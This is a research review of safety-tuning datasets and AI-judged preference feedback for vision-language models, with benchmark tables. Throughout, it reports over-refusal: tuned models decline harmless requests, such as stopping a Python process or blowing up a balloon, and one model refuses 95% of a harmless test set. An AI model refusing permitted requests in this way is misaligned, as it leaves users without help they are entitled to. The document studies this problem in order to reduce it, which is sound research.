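VLGuard, a dataset by Zong and colleagues, covers privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. Its training set has 2,000 images from existing collections, including private photos, hateful memes and objectionable adverts. GPT-4V wrote all the text, using the same prompt for every image. For each of the 977 harmful images, it wrote one request and an answer explaining the harm. For each of the 1,023 safe images, it wrote a safe request with a normal answer and a harmful request with a refusal. This makes about 3,000 pairs of requests and answers, and two thirds of the answers decline or warn.

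One of the safe images shows a beer. The safe request is for the brand, and the answer is Grolsch. The harmful request is for instructions on making a fake ID to buy such a beer, and the answer is a refusal with an explanation that this is illegal.

Developers can mix VLGuard into the usual instruction-tuning data, where its refusals make up about 0.3% of LLaVA-1.5's examples. They can also add it afterwards, by briefly training a finished VLM on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples. This took less than an hour on two GPUs for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered. The last column measures helpfulness, as the share of safe requests for which GPT-4V preferred the model's answer to its own:

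| LLaVA-1.5 | Harmful request, safe image | Harmful image | XSTest, unsafe questions | XSTest, safe questions | Wins against GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 87.5% | 72.6% | 26.5% | 91.2% | 18.8% |
| 7B, VLGuard added afterwards | 0.9% | 0.2% | 6.0% | 80.8% | 19.0% |
| 7B, VLGuard mixed in | 0.9% | 0.9% | 4.0% | 82.4% | 20.8% |
| 13B, original | 80.7% | 55.9% | 10.0% | 85.2% | 21.5% |
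| 13B, VLGuard added afterwards | 1.3% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 77.2% | 21.4% |
| 13B, VLGuard mixed in | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 84.0% | 21.4% |

The first two columns overstate the method's benefit, because GPT-4V wrote those test requests in the same way as the training data. XSTest, a separate set of text-only questions, is better evidence. The smaller model's harmful answers also fell by more than three quarters on that test. On both halves of XSTest, the tuned 7-billion-parameter models did better than Vicuna, the language model they are built on.

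Three people also compared LLaVA-1.5's answers before and after tuning, without knowing which were which. They preferred the tuned models' replies in 90% to 100% of cases for harmful requests and in 42% to 55% for safe ones. With only 30 requests of each kind, the figures for safe requests are consistent with no change in quality.

Text-only safety data had a narrower effect. It stopped the 7-billion-parameter model from answering any of AdvBench's harmful text requests, but the model still answered 85.1% of the harmful requests that came with a safe image. VLGuard also worked on a kind of harm missing from its training data. After training on 500 images, none related to privacy, the model answered no requests about the test set's privacy-related images. Both results suggest that the model learned something general about declining requests with images.

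### What the examples teach

*Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of VLGuard matter by altering one at a time. The researchers removed the safe requests, swapped the images for unrelated harmless ones, or replaced every detailed refusal with a single stock sentence.

They then used no harmful requests at all. They took 2,000 conversations from a medical image dataset and replaced one answer in each with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". Each version also included 5,000 ordinary examples. The table shows the share of requests that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered. The first column comes from MM-SafetyBench, a test that pairs harmful requests with images:

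| Safety data | Harmful requests with images | XSTest, unsafe questions | XSTest, safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 96.4% | 24.5% | 92.0% |
| VLGuard | 0.2% | 3.5% | 77.2% |
| VLGuard without safe requests | 0.2% | 4.0% | 76.8% |
| VLGuard with unrelated images | 0.2% | 7.0% | 79.2% |
| VLGuard with a stock refusal | 0.1% | 1.0% | 70.8% |
| Refusals to harmless medical questions | 5.6% | 18.0% | 90.4% |

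None of the changes to VLGuard affected the first column much, and results for three other VLMs were mostly similar. Even the arbitrary medical refusals removed most of the harmful answers.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had never lost the ability to recognise harmful requests. After training on the medical version, in which 29% of the examples were refusals, it answered 5.6% of harmful requests and 99.9% of ordinary requests from LLaVA-1.5's own training data. If it had only learned to refuse 29% of all requests, it would have answered about 71% of the harmful ones. In their view, visual tuning had taught the model to comply with any request that has an image, and the new refusals reversed this. This fits the earlier finding that shifting LLaVA-1.5's internal vectors could restore its refusals without any training.

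But the content of the safety data matters in some conditions. On XSTest's text-only questions, the medical refusals reduced harmful answers by only 6.5 points, compared with 21 for VLGuard. The medical refusals also worked poorly when Wang and colleagues mixed them into the full instruction-tuning data. When they made up 2% of the mixture, or about 13,000 examples, the model still answered 58.9% of MM-SafetyBench's requests, and raising their share to 5% did not help.

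The model from the same run answered 99.4% of the requests in FigStep, another test of harmful requests with images. Zong and colleagues had cut LLaVA-1.5's rate on FigStep from 90.4% to zero by mixing in VLGuard, which has less than a sixth as many refusals. So when refusals are rare in the training data, it seems to help if they are given to requests that are actually harmful. Otherwise, the model may learn to decline only medical questions.

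After training on the medical refusals, the model also declined 11.6% of the requests in a set of ordinary image questions, compared with 1.0% after training on VLGuard. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because many of the medical questions had asked for a description of the image.

These results suggest that it isn't worth paying people to write careful refusals just to lower the harmful-answer rate, since a stock sentence worked just as well. Better-written answers may still improve the explanations. Some of the VLMs trained on medical refusals declined correctly but gave poor reasons.

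### Declining harmless requests

Zong and colleagues found that training on VLGuard alone made LLaVA-1.5 far too cautious. The share of XSTest's safe questions that it answered fell from 91.2% to 41.6%, and it declined to explain how to kill (stop) a Python process. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples raised the share to 80.8%. Text-only examples worked about as well, raising it to 81.1%.

The cost can be larger for a newer model that already refuses well. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on VLGuard and tested it on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that can look risky. GPT-4o-mini judged the results:

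| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Safety score out of 100 | Harmless requests declined | Average of five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3 | 21.0% | 78.0 |
| After VLGuard | 97.0 | 95.0% | 16.9 |
| After SafeGRPO | 99.0 | 20.0% | 78.8 |

VLGuard improved the safety score by less than 8 points but left the model refusing nearly every harmless request in the test. Rong and colleagues don't mention adding ordinary examples, and a lack of them may explain some of the damage. They attribute the collapse in general test scores partly to the model no longer answering in the required format.

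Their own method, SafeGRPO, uses machine-written labels instead of machine-written answers. GPT-5 labelled 3,000 pairs of images and requests, marking whether the image, the text and the combination of the two were safe. The VLM then wrote several answers of its own to each request, and reinforcement learning favoured the answers with the highest reward:

$$R = F \times (0.5\,T + 0.5\,B)$$

$F$ is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise. $T$ scores the model's safety labels from 0 to 1, and is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. $B$ is 1 if the model labels the combination correctly and also declines an unsafe request or answers a safe one. A model that declines a harmless request therefore loses at least half of the reward. VLGuard contains harmless requests with normal answers, but training on them doesn't directly penalise refusals.

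Over-refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. VLGuard's standard detector searches for fixed phrases, including "self-care" and "harm reduction", which also occur in helpful answers. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) therefore treats its over-refusal rates from this detector as upper bounds.

### Refusals that depend on surface features

A model may decline harmless requests because it has learned to react to their wording rather than their meaning. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that requests starting with "Share" in VLGuard were always harmful. When they reworded VLGuard's harmless test requests to start with that word, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with VLGuard mixed into its training data declined 91.8% of them, compared with 4.5% of the original versions. Without VLGuard, the model declined 0.4% of both versions.

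The over-refusal extends beyond one odd word. The tuned model also declined 68.7% of unmodified harmless requests from SPA-VL, another safety dataset, up from 14.7% before tuning. VLGuard's own test therefore greatly understates over-refusal. GPT-4V wrote both parts of VLGuard from the same prompt, which probably made their phrasing similar. Several human writers might have produced more varied requests, but nobody seems to have tested this.

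Chen and colleagues tried to solve this by not training on refusals. One of their methods, a form of machine unlearning, scrambles the model's internal vectors for harmful requests while training it as usual on harmless ones. The resulting model refused only 7.6% of the reworded requests, and its scores on general tests fell by one or two points in most cases. But it also rarely refused harmful requests, and instead gave irrelevant replies to 94% of them, which is safe but leaves the user without an explanation.

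The wording of the refusal can also matter, according to a text-only experiment. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal into an apology, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason for declining. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, which had no earlier instruction tuning, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples in several versions:

| Answer to harmful requests in the training data | AdvBench, harmful requests answered | XSTest, safe questions answered |
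|---|---|---|
| Apology, then reason | 2% | 39% |
| Apology only | 3% | 48% |
| Reason only | 2% | 71% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 4% | 80% |

After training on answers with an apology, the model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. When trained without the apology, it gave instructions for the balloon but still warned against blowing up a house. Kim and Kim think the model learns to associate the apology with words that are common in harmful requests, while a specific reason relates the answer to what the person wants to do. Leaving out the apology slightly increased harmful answers on a second test, from 2% to 6%.

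This fits Wang and colleagues' result for stock refusals, which made two of their four VLMs decline about six percentage points more of XSTest's safe questions and had little effect on the other two. Careful wording may therefore help more with avoiding over-refusal than with preventing harmful answers. A model can supply that wording, as in Kim and Kim's work, where a larger Llama model rewrote the answers.

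Images can also make models refuse harmless requests. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then declined 63% of them and GPT-4o-mini declined 46%, both up from 12%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. In LLaVA-1.5, a blank image instead suppressed refusals of harmful requests. Safety training may have overcorrected for this in some newer models, but Zhang and colleagues tested finished models, so they can't tell which training data was responsible.

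Training a model to refuse harmful requests in words may also fail to make it refuse when it answers in another form. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on harmful requests about images. After training on question-and-answer safety examples, the model's refusal rate rose from 78.0% to 86.5% when it was asked to answer in words, but fell from 9.7% to 1.8% when the same requests asked it to mark a place in the image.

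Training on both forms raised the two rates above 92%. To limit over-refusal, Shayegani and colleagues added harmless requests with the model's own correct answers. The model still refused 24.7% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, up from 15.3%, but this is far below the 95% that Rong and colleagues measured after VLGuard tuning on a related model.

### Safety data without images

VLGuard needed suitable images as well as text. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SEA*, replaced the images with synthetic embeddings, which are sets of numbers in the form that a VLM's image encoder produces. SEA starts from a text-only safety dataset. For each harmful request, it takes the encoder's output for a blank image and adjusts it until the VLM describes it as showing the harmful object or activity. The model's own weights stay fixed. The loss is

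$$L(E) = -\frac{1}{2}\left[\log p(y_1 \mid x_1, E) + \log p(y_2 \mid x_2, E)\right]$$

where $E$ is the embedding, $x_1$ asks what the image shows, $x_2$ asks about its style, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the desired answers. A vaguer request, with "this product" or "this activity" in place of the harmful words, then goes with the embedding and the original refusal. The VLM trains on these examples as if they contained real images.

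One embedding takes about 24 seconds on a consumer graphics card, so 3,000 take about 20 hours. Lu and colleagues compared the result with VLGuard and with ordinary text-only training on a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5:

| Safety training | Harmful answers, average | Harmful answers, hardest version of the test | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 62.8% | 1486 |
| VLGuard | 5.6% | 11.2% | 1304 |
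| Text only | 13.3% | 37.7% | 1157 |
| SEA | 1.9% | 2.7% | 1114 |
| Text only, preference training | 24.9% | 52.8% | 1433 |
| SEA, preference training | 10.0% | 23.2% | 1463 |

The test is again MM-SafetyBench. The original model's rate is much lower than the 96.4% Wang and colleagues reported, partly because they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as an answer, while the rate here counts only replies that GPT-4o-mini classified as unsafe.

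Models trained with SEA gave fewer harmful answers than those trained on VLGuard, even though SEA uses no real images. However, SEA rewrites requests much as MM-SafetyBench does, so its training data was probably closer to that benchmark than VLGuard's was. The two training sets also differ in their requests and answers, not only in their images.

SEA's ordinary version lowered the MME score by 372 points, about twice as much as VLGuard did. With preference training, the score fell by only 23 points, but the model answered more harmful requests. Lu and colleagues did not measure how often the model refused harmless requests, so it is unclear how much of the safety gain came from refusing more requests of all kinds.

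Steering takes even less compute, because it changes a model's internal vectors as it runs and needs no training. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) takes the direction associated with refusal in text-only requests and applies it to requests with images. Stronger steering makes the model refuse more of the unsafe requests, but also more of the safe ones.

### Would human-written examples work better?

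No study seems to have directly compared human-written and machine-written safety examples for VLMs. Even projects that emphasise human feedback often use models to write the examples. For the dataset behind *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people filtered the images, but one VLM wrote the requests and several others wrote the answers. People can also contribute by judging answers, as in MM-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences that improved safety.

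Most of VLGuard's harmful-answer rates are already near zero on the tests used here, so human-written refusals could hardly lower them. There is much more room to reduce over-refusal. A fair test would have people and a model write requests and answers for the same images, then check the models tuned on each set with harmless requests from an unrelated source.

Refusals may also become a smaller part of safety data. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse harmful requests, but *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training GPT-5 Thinking to be as helpful as it safely can. For a borderline request, the training data must then include a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details instead of a stock apology.

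## Can a model's judgements replace human feedback?

Instruction tuning gives a model one good answer to copy, while preference training gives it two answers to the same prompt and a judgement, from a person or another model, of which is better. Model judges work well for finding false statements in descriptions. In 2024, feedback from an open model that checked answers one claim at a time cut LLaVA-1.5's object-hallucination rate from 54.5% to 10.5%. Model judges are less reliable at predicting which of two acceptable answers people will prefer. The experiments that compare human and AI feedback change both the judge and the answers, so none of them shows which judge is better for training.

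### How preference training works

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ (here an image and a question), a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Developers can use such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score $r$. Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

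The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that the first answer is better. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 3 points higher, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. The VLM then writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the VLM close to its original behaviour, which makes it harder to get high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

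Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the VLM on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives the whole answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the corresponding probability for a copy frozen before training. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change in these probabilities gives the same loss, so the model stays closer to the copy.

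One pair comes from Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*. The question is whether there is an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. The preferred answer denies it, and the rejected answer places the clock on the right of the image. Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that training makes the preferred answer twice as likely as before and the rejected one a quarter as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss becomes

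$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 4)\big) = -\log \sigma(0.21) = 0.59$$

Lowering the loss to 0.1 would require the odds between the two answers to shift by a factor of about six billion. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if both answers had 50 tokens, changing each token's probability by 20% to 25% would be enough.

GPT-4V wrongly preferred the answer that said there was no clock, while every person who checked the pair said the clock was there. Because the loss uses the label whether or not it is right, training on this pair pushes the model to deny an object that is in plain view.

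### How often GPT-4V agreed with people

VLFeedback has 82,400 prompts. At least four VLMs from a pool of 12 answered each prompt, and GPT-4V rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations. Answers to the same prompt were then compared by their average rating, which produced 399,400 pairs. In one pair, the answers contradict each other about a clock, but GPT-4V rated both 5 for helpfulness and 5 for ethics. Only their faithfulness ratings differed, at 5 and 1.

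The ratings cost about 0.4 cents per prompt. Li and colleagues list a cost of 50 cents per example for an earlier human-labelled set, although elsewhere they put the ratio at only about 45 to 1. To see whether the cheaper judgements were good enough, they had people compare answers under the same guidelines, on 200 pairs of each kind:

| Prompts | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and GPT-4V |
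|---|---|---|
| General | 76% | 76% |
| Safety testing | 69% | 71% |

With 200 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of roughly six points, so the difference in the second row could be due to chance. GPT-4V agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

That makes GPT-4V comparable to one annotator, but not to a panel. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each person finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 76% when $p$ is about 0.86. By the same calculation, GPT-4V would also be right about 86% of the time. A majority vote among three such people would be right about 95% of the time. These numbers are rough, because real disagreements also include differences in taste.

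The kind of mistake also matters, because random slips by different people partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, while a model can learn a recurring bias. In another example, GPT-4V preferred a long, rambling description of cows in a barn to a single sentence about a cow and a calf. All the annotators disagreed, because the long answer was badly written and mentioned ear tags that weren't there. Li and colleagues warn that GPT-4V may favour wordy but inaccurate answers in general, though two examples aren't enough to establish how common this is.

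### Results of training on each kind of feedback

The first preference datasets for VLMs came from people and concentrated on hallucination. LLaVA-RLHF used 10,000 human comparisons to train a reward model, followed by reinforcement learning. For RLHF-V, people corrected the mistakes in about 1,400 model answers, and each corrected answer became the preferred one in a pair. Li and colleagues instead tuned Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO on GPT-4V's judgements, and named the result Silkie. They tested both approaches:

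| Model | MME, perception | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA before preference training | 1315.7 | 1.76 | 29.4 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, human feedback | 1203.3 | 2.05 | 29.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1439.1 | 2.89 | 45.7 |
| Silkie, GPT-4V's feedback | 1539.6 | 3.02 | 49.9 |

MMHal-Bench measures hallucination in free-form answers, and a higher score is better. Human feedback improved this score for LLaVA but lowered its MME score, while GPT-4V's feedback improved all three scores for Qwen-VL-Chat. The two pairs of rows differ in the starting model, the training method and the amount of data, and VLFeedback covers far more kinds of question than the human data, so they don't show that GPT-4V is the better judge.

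GPT-4V's ratings reflected more than a bias towards long answers or its own answers. The MME score fell to 1333.5 when Li and colleagues labelled the longest answer as the best, and to 1210.0 when they always labelled GPT-4V's own answer as the best. The second drop occurred partly because the trained model began writing detailed answers where the test called for short ones.

Li and colleagues also compared the two kinds of data at equal size, training Qwen-VL-Chat on either RLHF-V's human data or 1,400 of GPT-4V's pairs from VLFeedback. The human data reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores on MM-Vet and on MME's cognition tasks. GPT-4V's data improved perception and MM-Vet scores and left hallucination about the same, so each dataset helped with what it covered. The result for GPT-4V's data is a little surprising, because they found elsewhere that using less than a fifth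 of VLFeedback had almost no effect, and 1,400 prompts are less than 2% of it.

Coverage mattered for safety too. Training on all of VLFeedback did not significantly change the model's safety, probably because only 2,127 of the prompts were about safety. Training on those prompts alone raised the average score on RTVLM, a safety test, from 5.71 to 7.19, and the score for resisting attempts to get around safeguards from 2.14 to 5.31. The MME score rose slightly, but MME doesn't measure whether the model also began to decline harmless requests.

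### RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim method

GPT-4V was a proprietary model and much stronger than the models it judged. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, wanted feedback from open models, which were poor judges of whole answers. They therefore broke the job into smaller ones:

1. The VLM in training answers the same prompt several times, with the same settings but different random seeds.
2. A language model splits each answer into single factual claims and leaves out opinions.
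3. Each claim becomes a yes/no question. For example, the claim that a clock reads around 11:20 becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. An open VLM receives the image and the question, and gives a probability to "yes" and to "no". A claim counts as an error if "no" is more likely.
5. The answer with fewer errors becomes the preferred one in a pair.
6. The VLM trains on the pairs with DPO, then writes new answers for the next round.

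If the judge rejects three claims in one answer and one in another, the answers score -3 and -1, and the second is preferred. True details don't raise the score, so a short answer could win by leaving things out. To prevent this, the team removed pairs in which the preferred answer was too short, until the average difference in length was less than a word. They ran four rounds with 4,000 prompts each.

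With the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT as the judge, the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 were:

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 | After RLAIF-V | The judge itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with an invented object | 54.5% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Answers with any hallucination, labelled by people | 67.1% | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| MMStar, general ability | 33.3 | 35.4 | 51.6 |

The share of descriptions with an invented object fell by four fifths, but the share of answers with any hallucination fell by only a third. Common objects are the easiest part of an image to check. The second row is based on only 146 answers, but its drop is too large to be due to chance.

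The student hallucinated less than its judge, so the judge was evidently better at checking a claim than at avoiding hallucinations in its own descriptions. Yu and colleagues took this further by using a 12-billion-parameter model, OmniLMM, to judge its own answers. Its rate of invented objects fell from 19.4% to 4.5%, and its overall rate of hallucination fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, below GPT-4V's 45.9%. It was still less useful than GPT-4V, winning only 28.3% of comparisons against it on a test that weighed helpfulness and accuracy together.

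A model trained with DPO can also score its own answers, by comparing their probabilities with those from the frozen copy:

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Dividing by $T$, the number of tokens, removes a bias towards short answers. When the tuned LLaVA-1.5 generated 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, its rate of invented objects fell further, from 10.5% to 6.8%.

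Splitting the answers into claims made a large difference. In a smaller experiment, the team trained models on equal amounts of data from several kinds of feedback. They also had people check the pairs:

| Feedback | People found the preferred answer at least as good | Descriptions with an invented object after training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, one score for the whole answer | 66.7% | 53.1% |
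| OmniLMM, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V's ratings from VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |

The agreement rates are higher than the 76% that Li and colleagues measured for GPT-4V, partly because pairs of answers that people thought were equally good counted as correct. The first and last rows use the same judge, so the method of judging can matter as much as the choice of judge.

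### A comparison with human corrections

Yu and colleagues also compared their model feedback with RLHF-V's human corrections, using the same prompts. After training on the human data, 28.5% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 10.1% after training on their own data. The model judge may not account for all of this difference, because the pairs also differ in who wrote the answers.

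In RLHF-V, the rejected answers came from a few other models, and the preferred answers were human corrections of them. In RLAIF-V, LLaVA-1.5 wrote both answers, so it trained on its own typical mistakes, and the two answers in a pair were similar in style. To measure the effect, RLAIF-V kept its own rejected answers but replaced the preferred ones with RLHF-V's human-corrected answers. The rate rose from 10.1% to 25.7%, close to RLHF-V's 28.5%.

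Yu and colleagues report that the human answers were more accurate than the ones they replaced, but suspect that the model learned superficial differences between human and machine text rather than differences in accuracy. If so, human-written answers can be a disadvantage in DPO even when they are better. A fair comparison of human and model judges would have both label the same pairs of LLaVA-1.5's answers. Human feedback still helped, since training on data from both RLHF-V and RLAIF-V reduced hallucination more than training on RLAIF-V's data alone.

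### The case for human annotators

Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *MM-RLHF* (2025) that comparing good answers requires attention to small differences that models miss. They hired more than 50 annotators for two months, with eight experts to check the work. The annotators scored and ranked answers to about 30,000 prompts and explained their reasons, which produced more than 120,000 preference pairs. Questions with long answers took over eight minutes each on average. At that rate, the 9,575 such questions about images would alone take almost 1,300 hours.

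Annotators also wrote and altered answers, which a judge that only gives scores can't do. To turn ties into usable pairs, they wrote a correct answer when all the answers to a question were equally bad, and added deliberate errors to one when all were equally good.

To test model judges, Zhang, Yu and colleagues set aside 170 pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 74% of them, and ranked every pair correctly for half of the prompts. They conclude that GPT-4o performs well below human experts. But the annotators' own rankings were used as the correct answers, so the test doesn't show how often a second group of experts would have agreed with the first.

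Training with the human pairs had its largest effects on conversation and safety. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision, the win rate on a test of everyday conversations, WildVision, rose from 15.2% to 37.2%. The paper reports an average fall of 57% in unsafe behaviour, but its detailed results vary widely by model:

| Model | Unsafe behaviour before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
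| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 40.2% | 13.9% | 65% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 65.4% | 47.1% | 28% |
| InternVL2 1B | 46.6% | 38.9% | 17% |

These three falls average about 37%, and it isn't clear how the researchers arrived at 57%. Some of the safety prompts came from VLGuard, whose machine-written instruction data had already reduced harmful answers, so human judgement may not be essential to the improvement.

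The share of the 7-billion-parameter model's descriptions that contained an invented object fell only from 44.0% to 41.7%. RLAIF-V had reduced hallucination far more on a similar measure, but it started from a weaker model and its feedback focused almost entirely on false claims. MM-RLHF's pairs also cover many other things, including mathematics, charts and video.

### Can a small model improve on its own answers?

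Zhang, Yu and colleagues call self-improvement "currently unrealistic" for small VLMs, at least across a broad range of tasks. They had LLaVA-OneVision 7B write eight answers to each prompt, ranked the answers with various reward models and trained the model on the resulting pairs. Better reward models improved the results slightly, but training on human-labelled pairs worked much better.

They give two reasons. Sometimes all eight answers to a hard multiple-choice question were wrong, so even a perfect judge would have had no correct answer to choose. The reward models had also trained mostly on conversations and ordinary photos, so they judged mathematics and charts poorly.

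Both this result and RLAIF-V's could be right, although they seem to conflict. A model that describes a photo several times will usually make fewer mistakes in some versions than in others, whereas a model that can't solve a geometry problem may fail every time. MM-RLHF's comparison also has the same flaw as RLAIF-V's, but in the opposite direction. Its human-labelled answers came from much stronger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. The advantage over self-improvement may therefore come from those models' answers, and the human judgements may add less than the result suggests.

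### Do newer judges change the picture?

GPT-4V and GPT-4o are old models, and their successors are better judges of some things. *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test from 2025 with 5,211 pairs labelled by experts, found that the best judges then available were right 72% of the time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, tested GPT-5.2 on the 4,711 pairs that are public. They also tested a reward model of their own with 8 billion parameters:

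| Type of pair | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 74.8% | 99.8% | 93.7% |
| Short questions about images | 87.2% | 85.9% | 89.1% |
| Mathematics | 67.6% | 78.2% | 87.0% |
| Knowledge | 72.0% | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| Correctness of general answers | 62.6% | 60.7% | 79.5% |
| General preference | 69.0% | 57.5% | 71.6% |
| All pairs | 70.8% | 75.3% | 79.3% |

GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on safety and much better than GPT-4o at mathematics. But it did worse on general preference, where random guessing would give 50%. A more capable model's judgements don't necessarily match people's preferences.

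Even the safety result depends on the test. On the safety pairs in MM-RLHF's test, about 32 of 170, GPT-5.2 chose the safer answer only 59.4% of the time. That is a small sample, and MM-RLHF's own reward model got only 69% of those pairs right when it had the annotators' written explanations. Either the pairs are unusually hard or some of the labels are doubtful.

Results for the same judge can also differ between papers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report a score of 58.2% for GPT-4o on MM-RLHF's test, while the original paper reports 74%. Different prompts or versions could explain the gap, but such differences make small gains between generations of judges hard to interpret. On the same pairs, GPT-5.2 scored 68.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.4%.

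Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, asked models to choose the best of four answers instead of the better of two. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On 240 prompts with images, GPT-5 picked the answer that people had ranked first 87.1% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 72.9% of the time. GPT-5's own answers were among those ranked, so a preference for them would have raised its score if people often ranked them first.

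On 495 video questions, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each right about half the time. People's votes were also inconsistent, sometimes forming circles in which one answer beat a second, the second beat a third and the third beat the first. To get a consistent ranking, Yang and colleagues had to discard 22% of the preferences in the combined data. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore come from noise in the human votes they were scored against.

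*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gap between people and models. Gemini 3 Pro judged 74% to 80% of pairs correctly, depending on the task, compared with over 90% for people. But three of the four tasks involve generating or editing images, and only the fourth, visual reasoning, resembles answering questions about them. On visual reasoning, GPT-5 scored 70.2%, while GPT-4o scored 51.9%, little better than guessing.

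The way the researchers chose the pairs also widened the gap. For the three image-generation tasks, they discarded pairs on which nearly all of nine model judges agreed, because those were too easy, and then pairs on which people disagreed or had no clear preference. The remaining pairs were hard for models but clear to people, so the gap is a poor guide to the gap on an ordinary mixture of pairs. For the reasoning task, three annotators all had to agree that the preferred answer's reasoning was sound.

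In this test, judges had two weaknesses that matter for preference training. They were up to 12 points less accurate when both answers came from the same model, the kind of pair RLAIF-V relies on. On the reasoning task, they also favoured answers with pictures, and their accuracy was 28 to 49 points lower when people preferred the text-only answer.

Checking claims one at a time can also help newer judges. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) had a VLM describe the images, list the claims in each answer and check them against its description before scoring. Without training, this raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. Each test had 500 pairs, so the second gain could be due to chance. After training, the judge averaged 77.0% on *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro, while using only 3 billion parameters per token.

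Before this training, the judge chose the first answer about twice as often as the second. Kumar and colleagues almost removed this bias by swapping the answers during training and rewarding the judge when it still preferred the same answer.

Models and people still often disagreed in August 2026. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) compared a Gemini model's judgements with people's on whether multimodal models' outputs were correct. They agreed 70.8% of the time overall and 66.5% of the time for images. Both marked between 50% and 60% of the outputs as correct, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 50%. Scott's $\pi$, which corrects for chance, was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. The Gemini judge had the same input material as the people, so missing context doesn't explain the disagreement.

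### Training reward models on human or machine labels

A judge's test score doesn't show how useful its labels are for training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues come closer to measuring that. They trained one reward model on 50,000 of MM-RLHF's human-labelled pairs and another on 50,000 pairs that GPT-5.2 had labelled:

| Test | Human labels from MM-RLHF | Labels from GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 51.2% | 75.9% |
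| *Multimodal RewardBench* | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| MM-RLHF's own test | 94.7% | 77.1% |
| All pairs together | 71.2% | 77.5% |

The human labels were better only on the test from the same project. On VL-RewardBench, which mostly tests hallucination and reasoning, the model trained on the human labels did barely better than guessing.

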